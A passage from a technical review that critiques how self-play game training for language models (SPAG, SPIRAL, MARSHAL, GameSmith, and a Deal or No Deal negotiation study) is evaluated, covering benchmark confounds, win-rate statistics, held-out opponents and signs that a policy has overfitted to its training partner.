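Answers that the test failed to register seem to have a large effect on MARSHAL's results. Yuan and colleagues tested each model alone on seven benchmarks and report averages of 60.74 for the untrained Qwen3-4B, 62.79 for their generalist (trained on all three games) and 63.75 for a SPIRAL model. Most of the generalist's gain comes from AQUA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, where the score rose from 39.8 to 52.0. Without AQUA, the untrained model averages 64.2, the generalist 64.6 and the SPIRAL model 65.8. The untrained model scores 80.7 on AQUA when several copies of it debate, under different evaluation software. Debate may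 help, but a doubling suggests that the first test often missed answers the model could produce.

Yuan and colleagues put more weight on those multi-agent systems, where the generalist gained 3.5 points in the debate system and 3.0 in AutoGen, a cooperative system. The most striking gain, ten points on the AIME mathematics competition in AutoGen, amounts to three more problems out of 30. Part of the improvement is again in form, since formatting errors and similar faults fell by about 7% in their analysis of debate failures. Form doesn't explain all of it, though, because failures of coordination, such as ignoring the other participant, fell by 11.5%.

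SPAG's scores call for similar caution. One pass over the instruction data lowered LLaMA-2-7B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 45.80 to 35.17, and a second pass raised it to 44.17. The model is unlikely to have lost and regained that much knowledge. That second change in MMLU alone raised the eight-benchmark average by 1.4 points, about as much as all three rounds of self-play did.

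Li and colleagues tested the role of format by keeping the game prompts and boxed moves but deleting the teacher's reasoning. The average score fell from 45.5 to 28.8, so practice at writing boxed moves did not produce the gain. The test does not isolate the effect of format, however, because the model was also learning to answer without reasoning. A better control would keep some reasoning and make the problems trivial.

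The reward itself may also hardly matter. Liu and colleagues cite *Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Shao and colleagues, for the idea that randomised rewards might raise scores by strengthening behaviour the base model already has. To check this, Liu and colleagues trained against an opponent that moves at random, and performance collapsed. But sensible play still beats a random opponent more often than careless play does, so that reward carries some information. A cleaner test would keep the self-play games and award each win by coin toss. If reasoning scores still rose, the quality of play could not be the cause.

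### Why base models gain more

A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has also learned to answer requests. SPIRAL's gains differ sharply between base models and models with some such further training:

| Model | Type | Untrained on games | Imitating games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
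| Octothinker-8B-Base | Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | Trained to reason | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 74.3 | 71.9 | 75.3 |

The last row gives averages recalculated from the individual scores. Liu and colleagues report averages of 74.10 and 75.91 for the first and last figures, which would make the gain 1.8 points instead of 1.0.

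A ceiling on scores may explain part of the pattern, but it cannot be the main explanation. The DeepSeek model had little room to improve because it already solved 90.8% of the MATH500 mathematics problems before it played any games. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 23.9 and gained only 2.0 points, despite having plenty of room to improve.

More likely, the base models lacked a basic skill that the others already had. Qwen3-4B-Base wrote 4,061 tokens per turn at the start of training, when its games averaged fewer than two moves, and 1,609 by step 128. It had evidently learned to stop and give a usable move, a skill that would help on any test with a checkable answer.

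The most informative experiment combined SPIRAL with ordinary reinforcement learning on 12,000 mathematics problems. The base model averaged 34.0, compared with 46.0 after mathematics training alone and 44.5 after SPIRAL alone. If the two had taught separate skills, the combination might have reached about 56. SPIRAL followed by mathematics reached 46.5, and the reverse order reached 48.1 when calculated from the individual scores (the printed average is 47.9). Most of a base model's gain from self-play therefore overlaps with what it would learn from solving problems without an opponent. Self-play added between half a point and about two points to the result of mathematics training alone, close to its gains on models that had already been through instruction or reasoning training.

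GameSmith reports a slight exception, in which GLM-4-9B gained 10.8 points from distillation even though it was already instruction-tuned. A stronger teacher can apparently supply reasoning habits that an instruction-tuned model lacks. Self-play then added only 0.3 points, so this exception does not favour self-play.

### The case for changing opponents

Liu and colleagues extend their argument against fixed opponents to explain why self-play should produce general reasoning. In self-play the opponent learns to counter each trick, so a model can keep winning only with methods that work against any opponent, such as going through the possible cases or calculating the average result of each move. Those methods are also useful in mathematics.

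Liu and colleagues' comparison of opponents fits this account. Self-play on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's reasoning score from 34.0 to 43.4. Training on the same game against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite left the score at 33.4, and training against Mistral-Small-3 lowered it to 29.6. The Gemini-trained model's win rate against Gemini still rose from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384, which Liu and colleagues interpret as the model learning to exploit a fixed opponent.

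Self-play may have worked better because the opponent was equally strong, not because it kept changing. The 0% points to this explanation because a learner that loses every game gets the same reward whatever it does and has nothing to learn from. When a player wins a share $p$ of games scored +1 or −1, the variance of the result is $4p(1-p)$, which is zero at $p = 0$ and greatest at $p = 0.5$. Self-play keeps the learner near $p = 0.5$ by construction. Training against a frozen opponent of about the learner's own strength would help to separate the two explanations, provided the tester replaced it with another frozen opponent once the learner became stronger.

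Liu and colleagues looked for the general methods directly, by having another model, GPT-4.1, read the written reasoning. They collected 290 games of Kuhn poker and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems from steps 0, 128 and 400. GPT-4.1 first grouped a sample into recurring patterns and then marked which traces contained each one. Late in training the shares were:

| Pattern | In poker | In mathematics |
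|---|---|---|
| Going through cases | 72% | 71% |
| Calculating expected value | 78% | 28% |
| Recognising a pattern | 35% | 45% |

The two percentages in the first row are similar, which Liu and colleagues call near-perfect transfer. But mathematics solutions often proceed by cases anyway, so the similarity is not evidence of transfer. Testing for transfer would require comparing how much the pattern increases during self-play training with how much it increases in a model that learned from mathematics problems or by imitation. Their figure tracks the patterns over time, but only for the self-play model.

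The choice of material and the prompts also favour the conclusion. The poker sample concentrates on games the model won, so it provides little evidence of how often the same patterns occur in losses. One prompt asks GPT-4.1 for the clearest examples of transfer from games to mathematics, and another asks it to explain why certain patterns transfer well. Both prompts presuppose the transfer that the analysis is meant to establish. Liu and colleagues checked some of the classifications by hand but do not report a rate of agreement.

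Most importantly for robustness, GPT-4.1 marked whether a pattern was present, not whether the reasoning was sound. In the printed example of pattern recognition in poker, the model holds a Jack, notes that its opponent has shown strong cards, and concludes that "betting might exploit their aggressive calling pattern". That bet would be a bluff, which gains nothing against an opponent who calls. The trace still counts as pattern recognition, even though it recommends a bad bet. Similarly, in a mathematics example about the ages of cosmic events, the model at step 128 divides the problem neatly into three cases but gets the rounding wrong.

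### From reasoning to robust play

Even perfect arithmetic would not make a poker model robust, because the best reply to a bet depends on how often the opponent bluffs, and self-play exposes the model only to its copy's bluffing rate. A model that plays as if nobody bets with a Jack will fold every Queen to a bet. Against an opponent who bets every Jack, folding the Queen loses an average of one chip more than calling would.

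Good play in games with hidden cards can also require randomness. In equilibrium, the second player in Kuhn poker calls with the Queen at random, a third of the time. If a model works out which move has the higher expected value and always plays it, an opponent can learn to exploit that consistency. Mathematics problems reward settling on one answer, so they give no practice in choosing between two moves with the right frequencies.

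In one example from Yuan and colleagues, reasoning improved but play got worse. The SPIRAL model with the best single-agent average in their comparison lost 0.301 chips per hand as first player in Kuhn poker against an equilibrium opponent, and 0.149 as second player. The untrained Qwen3-4B lost 0.148 and 0.141. A best response wins at least as much as an equilibrium opponent does, so averaging each model's losses over the two seats gives a lower bound on exploitability of 0.225 for the SPIRAL model and 0.145 for the untrained one. The SPIRAL model also lost more than the untrained model in Leduc poker.

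These minimums do not prove that the SPIRAL model is more exploitable than the untrained model, since an exact best response might find larger faults in the untrained one. Each test covered 1,000 games, and a difference of about 0.1 chips could arise by chance in that many, so in Kuhn poker only the gap in the first seat is strong evidence. SPIRAL's usual training also rewards winning a match over several hands, whereas this test counts chips in a single hand. Still, the SPIRAL model gained three points on reasoning benchmarks even though its play had a demonstrable weakness in one of the games SPIRAL uses for training.

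Play can also improve with little or no gain in reasoning scores. The model that Liu and colleagues trained against Gemini learned to beat that opponent in most games, but its reasoning average ended slightly below where it started. Beating one opponent is a narrow kind of good play. MARSHAL's generalist is a broader example. Its result against a near-equilibrium opponent in Leduc poker, which it had not trained on, improved by 28.7 points on a scale where 100 is the best possible. The same training added less than half a point over the six reasoning benchmarks other than AQUA.

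In SPAG and SPIRAL, reasoning scores and win rates against outside models rose together during training. Two quantities that both rise with training will correlate whether or not one helps the other. To use reasoning scores as a guide to robustness, a tester would need to know that, among models with the same amount of training, those that reason better also lose less to unfamiliar opponents. SPIRAL's single-game models allow a small comparison of this kind because each was trained for 400 steps. The Kuhn poker model averaged 43.4 on the reasoning benchmarks and the tic-tac-toe model 41.3, but their average win rates over six games against Gemini-2.0-Flash were almost identical, at 52.7% and 52.9%.

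## Testing against opponents absent from training

Only games against new opponents show how well a model plays against them. The score also depends on choices the tester makes beforehand: which opponents to use, who moves first, how to count draws and illegal moves, and how many games to play. SPAG, SPIRAL and MARSHAL differ on several of these points, so their win rates mean different things.

### Choosing the opponents

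Excluding an opponent from the training games may not be enough, because a model can pick up an opponent's habits without playing it, for instance by imitating records of its games. Qwen3-32B would therefore be a poor held-out opponent for a GameSmith model, which learned to play from Qwen3-32B's games.

Selecting checkpoints causes a milder form of the same problem. If a developer tests every checkpoint against Gemini and keeps the best one, its score against Gemini will be too high. The chosen checkpoint was probably lucky in that test, and it may be especially good at beating Gemini in particular. The final test needs an opponent that played no part in the selection.

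An opponent is a policy, so the same language model with a different prompt is a different opponent. The tester should record the prompt, the exact model version and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are. At temperature zero, a model gives nearly the same response to the same prompt every time, so two hundred games of tic-tac-toe could be only two distinct games, one with each player moving first, each repeated a hundred times.

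The test opponents should range from very weak to very strong. An opponent that picks legal moves at random is enough to identify models that cannot play at all. In games small enough to solve, a program that plays perfectly provides a fixed standard. Tic-tac-toe is the clearest case because correct play never loses, so a loss to any opponent means the model made a mistake. No such program exists for Adversarial Taboo, but human opponents would be a valuable addition there because all of a self-play model's training partners write like language models.

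SPAG used GPT-4, released in 2023, as its outside opponent, and SPIRAL used Gemini-2.0-Flash, released around the start of 2025. Scores against these opponents don't show how the trained models would do against stronger models released since.

A win rate alone doesn't show how much of the score came from self-play. Testers should also run the same test on the model from before self-play, an instruction-tuned model of similar size and, if possible, a model trained only to imitate good games.

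### Seats, draws and illegal moves

At the end of SPIRAL's training, the first player won 62.4% of self-play games. Both players were the same model, so a tester who always gave the trained model the first move could measure a win rate of about 62% against an equally strong opponent. If each side moves first in half the games, the first-move advantage cancels out.

Testers can do better still by playing each card deal or target word twice, swapping the seats for the second game. In Adversarial Taboo, for example, "panda" may be so easy to guess that the defender always wins. Each player then wins once, so the word adds no noise to the comparison. Because the two games are not independent, the tester should calculate the error from the scores of the pairs.

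Draws can count as half a win or as no win. If they count as half a win, the two players' scores always add up to 100%. Liu and colleagues evidently counted them as no win in matches between their three specialists, each trained on a single game. They report how often each specialist beat the other two. If every game had a winner and all pairs played equally often, the three rates would add up to 150%. They add up to 149.5% in Kuhn poker but only 130.8% in Simple Negotiation, so about 13% of the negotiation games had no winner. A model with a 33% win rate in negotiation may therefore have lost fewer than 67% of its games.

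The same sum reveals a weakness in the tic-tac-toe specialist. It had the highest win rate at tic-tac-toe, 57.5%, while the other two specialists won 45.5% and 40.5% of their games. These rates total 143.5%, so about 4% of games were draws. Even if the tic-tac-toe specialist played in every one of those draws, it lost at least 36% of its games to two models that had never trained on tic-tac-toe, a game in which a player who plays correctly never loses.

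An illegal move should count as a loss, because a model that makes one has failed to play the game. The tester should also report how often each side made illegal moves and the win rate in games that both sides played legally. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether a model won by playing well or because its opponent could not follow the format.

### How many games to play

For a game without draws, the standard error of a win rate $p$ over $n$ independent games is

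$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model wins 54% of 200 games, the standard error of its win rate is $\sqrt{0.54 \times 0.46 / 200} = 0.035$, or 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 47% to 61%, so the result is compatible with both an even match and a clear advantage.

The tester needs four times as many games to halve the error. The table gives the number of games needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level. The last column is for comparing two models that each play the same opponent, where both win rates contribute error.

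| True difference | One model against an even score of 50% | Two models near 50%, games for each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 190 | 390 |
| 5 points | 780 | 1,560 |
| 4 points | 1,220 | 2,450 |
| 2 points | 4,900 | 9,800 |

Draws reduce the standard error when they count as half a win. If a model wins 30% of its games, draws 48% and loses 22%, its score is again 54%, but the standard error over 200 games is 2.5 points instead of 3.5. An error of 2.5 points is still too large to rule out an even match.

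Results in chips can be noisier. When both sides play Kuhn poker well, the result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 1.2 chips, so the average over 1,000 hands has a standard error of about 0.04. A perfect first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip (0.056) per hand. That is only about one and a half standard errors, so 1,000 hands are too few to distinguish the loss from breaking even.

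In a game this small, the tester can avoid most of the noise. A single hand has only 12 decision points, because each player can hold three cards and face two situations with each. Sampling the model's choice 200 times at each point takes 2,400 responses and gives estimated choice frequencies, each uncertain by at most 3.5 percentage points. From these frequencies, the tester can calculate the average payoff against any known policy exactly, without playing any hands. The method does not carry over directly to SPIRAL's version, because the prompt there also contains earlier rounds.

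Playing more games does not make up for testing against too few opponents. Ten thousand games against Gemini would measure the fine-tuned model's score against Gemini very precisely but would not show how it performs against other opponents.

### SPAG against GPT-4

Cheng and colleagues tested their models on 168 words for everyday objects. Each model played every word twice against GPT-4, once as attacker and once as defender, and a draw counted as half a win. They had first used 150 words of their own choosing, then took the 168 from an existing list for Twenty Questions. An outside list is better because the developer cannot favour words that suit the model.

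The win rate rose with each of the three rounds of self-play that followed the imitation stage. Such a rise is not guaranteed, since the negotiation model that Liao and colleagues trained on a zero-sum game did not improve against GPT-4. With 336 games and no draws, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points if the games are independent. A single gain of two or three points between consecutive rounds would therefore be weak evidence of improvement, but a rise over all three rounds is more convincing.

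GPT-4 is only partly a held-out opponent. The models never played it, but in the imitation stage they copied the winners of its games against itself. The losers were GPT-4 too, so every record was an example of how to beat it. Imitation had therefore already adapted the models to GPT-4's way of hinting and answering. This does not explain why the win rate kept rising afterwards, because the self-play rounds added no new GPT-4 games.

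The test words were probably familiar as well, since the 50,000 frequent words used in self-play should include most names of everyday objects. Cheng and colleagues do not mention removing the test words from training. A stricter test would use words that the models had never played and an opponent whose games they had never copied.

The treatment of invalid games is a further problem. Cheng and colleagues ignored games in which a player broke the rules. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 60 of 336 games, and wins 150, draws 20 and loses 106 of the others. Its win rate is then

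$$\frac{150 + 10}{276} = 58.0\%$$

If the 60 invalid games count as losses, the win rate falls to $160/336 = 47.6\%$. These numbers are invented, but they show that leaving out invalid games can turn a losing record into a winning one. Leaving them out can also distort comparisons between rounds if later models break the rules less often. It is especially unclear how the evaluation treated one common violation, the attacker saying the target word. The prompt tells the attacker that it loses if it does this, but the evaluation may have dropped such games as invalid.

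Cheng and colleagues also matched attackers against defenders from different training rounds. Defenders from later rounds did better, and the paper describes no similar trend for attackers. Such matches can expose cycling, and steady improvement is evidence against it, at least for defenders. But every player was trained from the same imitation model. If all the attackers give away the word with obvious hints, a defender can improve just by guessing sooner, which might not work against an attacker who gives subtler hints. These matches are therefore a less demanding test than the games against GPT-4.

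### SPIRAL against Gemini-2.0-Flash

Liu and colleagues trained SPIRAL's main model on three games, then tested it against Gemini-2.0-Flash in those games and three others. In Snake, players steer snakes around a grid, collecting apples and avoiding collisions. In Pig Dice, players roll a die repeatedly to collect points but lose that turn's points if they roll a 1. In Truth and Deception, one player tries to persuade the other to pick the false statement from a pair.

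| Game | Random moves | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 24.5% | 17.5% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| Kuhn poker | 31.3% | 21.5% | 48.5% | 53.9% |
| Simple Negotiation | 8.2% | 15.6% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| Snake | – | 7.8% | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Pig Dice | – | 0.2% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| Truth and Deception | – | 49.6% | 75.5% | 84.0% |
| Average | – | 18.7% | 57.6% | 59.5% |

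Gemini is a held-out opponent because the self-play model did not play against it or imitate its games during training. However, it is not a strong opponent. A player choosing random moves won 24.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini, while a competent player should never lose to random moves. Gemini may have lost these games through poor or illegal moves.

Self-play raised the average win rate to 40.8 points above the base model's but only 1.9 points above the instruction-tuned model's. The rates are printed without the number of games, but the 0.2% in Pig Dice implies at least 400 games there, because one win in fewer games would round to more than 0.2%. If every rate comes from 400 games, the 1.9-point difference has a standard error of about 1.2 points and could easily be due to chance.

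In the three games that the self-play model trained on, the instruction-tuned model averages 49.1% and the self-play model 47.1%. The gap comes from negotiation, where the instruction-tuned model wins 46.2% of the time and the self-play model 33.2%. The specialist that trained only on negotiation wins just 39.1%. Negotiation is the most conversational of the three games, so general training in dialogue may help more there.

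The same model appears much stronger in another set of figures, which track its win rate against Gemini during training. At step 400 its win rates are 83.3% in tic-tac-toe, 62.5% in Kuhn poker and 56.3% in negotiation, an average of 67.4%. All the poker and negotiation rates in this set are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests 16 games per measurement and a standard error of about 12 points. The tic-tac-toe rates include 42.9% and 83.3%, which match 6 wins in 14 games and 10 in 12, as if draws had been excluded. The small sample and the different treatment of draws may explain the gap between the two sets, so the lower figures are safer to quote.

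### How much of the gain is legal play

In tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, the base model did worse than a player choosing random legal moves, so it probably lost many games by breaking the rules or the required format. If so, part of its later improvement must have come from learning to make valid moves.

Suppose the base model forfeits a share $f$ of its games and wins a share $w$ of the rest. In tic-tac-toe,

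$$(1-f)\,w = 0.175$$

If the model before training plays no better than random in the games it finishes, $w$ is 0.245 and $f$ is 29%. If it plays those games as well as the trained model, $w$ is 0.543 and $f$ is 68%, and all of the gain from training would come from legal play. In Kuhn poker, $f$ ranges from 31% to 60% under the same two assumptions. Self-play games averaged only 1.69 moves before training, which makes a high forfeit rate plausible. Counting the illegal moves would show the actual rate.

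A better guide is the model that learned only by imitating Qwen3-32B's winning games. It had the chance to learn legal play, and some tactics, without playing itself:

| Game | Base model | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 17.5% | 46.9% | 54.3% |
| Kuhn poker | 21.5% | 43.6% | 53.9% |
| Simple Negotiation | 15.6% | 26.7% | 33.2% |
| Average | 18.2% | 39.1% | 47.1% |

Self-play gained 29 points on average, and imitation gained 21. The 8-point difference is a fairer estimate of the benefit of self-play against this opponent. With 400 games per rate, it is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. Some of it could still come from fewer illegal moves, if self-play taught the format more thoroughly than imitation did.

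### One opponent in Pig Dice

Pig Dice contributes more than any other game to the improvement in SPIRAL's average. The model never trained on the game, yet its win rate rose from 0.2% to 99.8%, which accounts for 16.6 of the 40.8 points. But the instruction-tuned model and the tic-tac-toe specialist also won 97.6% each, the poker specialist won 98.8%, and the negotiation specialist won 98.6%. The three specialists performed about equally well against Gemini.

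Games between the specialists gave a completely different picture:

| Specialist | Against Gemini-2.0-Flash | Against the other two specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 97.6% | 56.7% |
| Kuhn poker | 98.8% | 91.7% |
| Simple Negotiation | 98.6% | 1.1% |

The negotiation specialist lost almost every game to both others. The poker specialist must also have beaten the tic-tac-toe specialist in roughly 85% of their games to reach 91.7% overall. The test against Gemini did not show either of these large differences.

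The figures do not show how Gemini lost, but a simple example can reproduce the pattern. In the usual version of Pig Dice, a player can stop rolling to bank the turn's points, and the first to reach 100 wins. Suppose Gemini nearly always rolls until it loses the turn's points. Almost any opponent that banks points will then beat it. A player who banks after every successful roll gains 20/6, or about 3.3 points per turn, and needs about 30 turns to win. A player who waits until the turn is worth 20 points gains about 8 per turn and needs about 13. Both would beat Gemini nearly every time, even though the second player would nearly always beat the first. Gemini might instead have lost by making illegal moves, which would also hide differences in skill between its opponents.

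A score close to 0% or 100% against one opponent is therefore a reason to test against another. Liu and colleagues present the poker specialist's 91.7% as evidence that skill with probabilities carries over from poker. It may carry over, but half of the poker specialist's games were against the negotiation specialist, which hardly ever won, so the rate also partly reflects that opponent's weakness. Testers should report the result for each pair of players, and the worst result along with the average.

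Kuhn poker is a less extreme example. The poker specialist won 64.2% of its games against the other specialists but only 48.5% against Gemini, the same rate as the instruction-tuned model. The other two specialists won 24.4% and 16.8% against Gemini, less than the 31.3% won by random moves, so beating them is weak evidence of skill at poker.

### MARSHAL against search and equilibrium opponents

Yuan and colleagues tested their models over 1,000 games against programs rather than other language models. In games without hidden information, the opponent used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations before choosing a move. In poker, it followed an exact or approximate equilibrium policy. The models had not trained on two of the games: Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four, and Leduc Hold'em, a larger poker game than Kuhn poker.

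An equilibrium opponent provides a standard that Gemini cannot, because the best possible result against it is the known value of the game. Games against such an opponent can still fail to reveal a model's particular faults.

The table below shows the specialists' scores, where 100 is the best possible. Each cell gives the score for moving first, then the score for moving second.

| Trained on | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | Connect Four | Leduc Hold'em |
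|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 75.30 / 32.10 | 74.15 / 3.42 | 30.65 / 14.85 | 58.36 / 27.65 |
| Kuhn poker | 69.85 / 25.50 | 79.04 / 22.49 | 27.60 / 12.70 | 63.94 / 62.10 |
| Mini Hanabi | 71.90 / 7.35 | 72.52 / 9.29 | 26.75 / 5.75 | 37.36 / 55.12 |

The models' scores differ much more when they move second than when they move first. In tic-tac-toe, the three first-player scores are within six points, while the second-player scores range from 7.35 to 32.10. The Mini Hanabi specialist, which trained only on a cooperative game, seems almost as good as the tic-tac-toe specialist when it moves first, but not when it moves second.

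All the tic-tac-toe and Connect Four scores are multiples of 0.05, which fits 1,000 games in each seat with a draw counted as half a win. On that reading, the tic-tac-toe specialist won at least 50.6% of its games as first player, because draws in all the others would add only 24.7 points to its score. A player who makes no mistakes never loses at tic-tac-toe, so the tree-search opponent was far from perfect, although Yuan and colleagues describe it as strong.

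The specialist also had serious faults. Its score of 32.10 as second player means that it lost at least 35.8% of those games, a minimum that assumes it won none and drew the rest. Self-play therefore did not produce a safe player, although the game is one of the simplest board games. The loss rate shows this more clearly than an average return, which could be mistaken for moderate success.

In Connect Four, the specialists scored between 5.75 and 30.65. The tic-tac-toe specialist did best whether moving first or second, which suggests that some of its skill in lining up marks may carry over. It led the poker specialist by only about three points when moving first and two when moving second. If each score comes from 1,000 games, chance could explain those leads, but not its larger lead over the Mini Hanabi specialist when moving second (14.85 to 5.75).

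The poker specialist had the clearest advantage in a game absent from training. Averaged over seats, it scored 63.0 in Leduc Hold'em, compared with 43.0 for the tic-tac-toe specialist and 46.2 for the Mini Hanabi specialist. Since Leduc Hold'em is also poker, the result is better evidence of transfer between related games than of how the model plays against unfamiliar opponents in a familiar game.

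Success in one of these games does not guarantee success in another. Yuan and colleagues trained a poker specialist with and without turn-level credit. The version trained without it had a higher average score in Kuhn poker, the training game (56.8 against 50.8), but a much lower one in Leduc Hold'em, a larger game (31.7 against 63.0). A developer who tested only on Kuhn poker would have chosen the version that did worse in Leduc Hold'em. However, each method may have had only one training run, and two runs of the same method can produce models of different strength. Playing more games with each finished model would not remove that uncertainty, so comparing the methods requires several training runs of each.

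The model trained on all three games improved in Leduc Hold'em and also gained 22.9 points in Simple Hanabi, another game absent from training. But it played this cooperative game with a copy of itself, so the score gives no evidence of how well it plays with or against unfamiliar players.

GameSmith's main results are all reasoning scores. Li and colleagues report win rates on held-out game variants in an appendix, which measure play more directly. But a held-out variant is a new game, so a win rate on it tests robustness to new opponents only if the opponent was also absent from training.

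## Recognising a policy that has overfitted to its training partner

A policy has overfitted when it does worse against new opponents than against training partners of the same strength, whereas a weak policy does badly against both. The difference is hard to see in self-play, because a model wins half its games against its own copy whatever it has learned. Testers have to look for other signs, which depend on how the policy came to rely on its partner.

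### Causes and their signs

Two copies of a model share conventions, such as how to read a vague phrase or fill in a form. These conventions cause no trouble while both players follow them. The sign of overfitting to them is a high rate of misunderstandings or failed games with outsiders and a low rate between copies. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) measured this effect in cooperative games, using 30 models in all 900 pairings, with 10,000 games per pairing. Scores rose steadily with the similarity between the new partner's choices and the training partner's. The relation may be less consistent in a zero-sum game, where an unfamiliar opponent may also be incompetent.

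Copies of a policy playing each other also never reach some positions, such as those that follow an opening neither of them plays. A policy that has overfitted in this way makes mistakes more often in these unfamiliar positions. In tic-tac-toe, a tester can sort the positions from test games by whether they occur in the self-play records, then use a perfect-play program to compare how often the policy makes losing moves in each group. If mistakes are equally common in both groups, the policy is weak rather than overfitted.

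Some self-play methods train a model only on the games it won, so a habit becomes more or less common relative to another depending on how often each wins against the copy of the model used as the opponent. If the copy exploits neither habit, both persist at roughly their old frequencies, even if one of them loses to every competent opponent outside training. A tester would see the same avoidable mistake round after round while the overall win rate rises.

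Self-play training can cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, which leaves the policy adapted only to its latest opponents. A policy with this problem has a win rate against its earlier checkpoints that rises and falls with their age, and drops below 50% against some of them.

### Deal or No Deal under strict competition

Liao and colleagues give a well-documented case of a harmful convention. In their negotiation game, Deal or No Deal, two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls, and each has private values for the items. After exchanging messages, each player privately submits a proposal for what it wants. If the proposals add up exactly to the items available, each player receives what it claimed. Otherwise both score zero.

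Let $X$ be what player 1's items are worth to player 1, and $Y$ what player 2's items are worth to player 2. The rewards are

$$R_1 = X + \lambda Y, \qquad R_2 = Y + \lambda X$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the game is cooperative. With $\lambda = 0$ each player is rewarded only for its own items, a setting Liao and colleagues call semi-competitive. With $\lambda = -1$ the rewards sum to zero.

In each of up to ten training rounds, GPT-3.5 played 500 games against itself. Every game produced two dialogues, one from each player's side. Liao and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the dialogues that scored above the round's average. In the strictly competitive version, the average is always zero and few games had a positive score, so they also kept dialogues from agreements worth zero.

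The model became better at reaching agreements with a copy of itself. It also played 100 games against GPT-4 after each round, but its results in those games did not improve. In a pilot with human players, it failed to reach an agreement in roughly 95% of games.

When Liao and colleagues read the dialogues, they found that the model had learned to submit the items its opponent should receive. Suppose the players have three books, two hats and a ball, and agree that A will take two books and the ball. The proposals, in the order books, hats and balls, could then be:

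| Who inverts | A submits | B submits | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2, 0, 1 | 1, 2, 0 | 3, 2, 1 | Agreement |
| Both | 1, 2, 0 | 2, 0, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | Agreement, with the shares swapped |
| Only A | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 2, 0 | 2, 4, 0 | No agreement |

Two copies that both invert never find out that anything is wrong. A simple model also shows how self-play can spread such a convention. Suppose a share $p$ of all proposals are inverted, independently of the other player's. An inverted proposal then leads to an agreement with probability $p$, and a normal one with probability $1-p$. Since the procedure trains only on agreements, the share in the next round is

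$$p' = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

Starting from a hypothetical 60%, the share grows to 69%, 84% and 96% in three rounds. An opponent who submits normal proposals would by then reach agreement in at most 4% of games. Under the same formula, the convention dies out if the share starts below 50%, so inverted proposals must somehow have gained a majority among the agreements used for training.

### Other explanations for the failure

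Liao and colleagues blame sparse reward. Before training, GPT-3.5 reached agreement with its copy in only 34 of 500 games (6.8%) in the two other versions, and agreements were even rarer under strict competition. With so few examples, inverted proposals could easily have become the majority by chance.

Sparse reward and overfitting are compatible explanations. Scarce data can explain how the convention started, and the fact that the copy followed the same convention explains why training never corrected it. A useful experiment would start strict competition from a model that already reaches agreements reliably. Liao and colleagues tried such a start, using games played by humans or GPT-4, but only for the other two versions.

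Another explanation is that agreement is pointless in this game. As Liao and colleagues note, talk is useless between fully rational players with opposed interests, since anything that helps the listener hurts the speaker. A player who claims every item can never score below zero, because the proposals match only if the opponent claims nothing. Both players can do this, so the value of the game is zero and claiming everything is an equilibrium policy. Neither player loses points when they fail to agree, so a flat score against GPT-4 could in principle come from two sensible players rejecting each other's proposals.

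The results do not fit well with the idea that the model learned to refuse bad deals. Such a model would also refuse bad deals from its copy, yet agreements between copies became more common. The model also had no way to learn refusal, because the procedure never trained on games that ended without an agreement.

Inverted proposals are a serious weakness as well as a misunderstanding, because an opponent who knew of the habit could exploit it by promising the model every item. The model would then submit the opponent's share, which is empty, and the opponent could claim everything and win by the largest possible margin. Opponents who submit their own agreed share do not exploit this. The games against GPT-4 and humans therefore showed that the model was incompatible with outsiders, but not how much it could lose to one.

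### Scores with humans in the semi-competitive version

The same method worked much better when each player cared only about its own items. The score with human players rose from 0.8 to 4.9:

| | Copy, before | Copy, after | Humans, before | Humans, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Games with an agreement | 6.8% | 96.4% | 13.3% | 76.5% |
| Score per agreement (calculated) | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.4 |

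The last row is the first divided by the second, so rounding makes the early figures approximate. Almost all of the improvement came from reaching more agreements. Liao and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the correlation between training rounds and score in games with humans, which was 0.29 over all games but −0.04 over games that ended in an agreement. The model had learned to follow the rules and stop inventing items, which helps with any partner, but it had not learned to bargain better.

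Both players gain from an agreement here, so a human has a reason to make the deal work that they wouldn't have in a zero-sum game. The comparison therefore shows that self-play can produce skills that work with unfamiliar players, but not that it would do so under strict competition.

Even this successful version shows signs of overfitting. The trained model reached agreement with its copy 20 percentage points more often than with humans, although some human players caused failures by not reading long messages. In games that ended in agreement, scores kept rising over training against its copy (a correlation of 0.34) but not against humans.

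Liao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on GPT-4's games, then trained it through three rounds of self-play. Over those rounds, it scored 5.5, 5.8 and 5.6 against a copy of itself, and 4.7, 5.8 and 3.6 with humans. In the last round, the self-play score barely changed while the human score fell by more than a third. Part of that fall may be chance, because the whole study included only 1,175 dialogues with humans, spread over many models. But a developer who tracked only self-play scores would have had no reason to check how the model performed with humans.

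### Shorter dialogues

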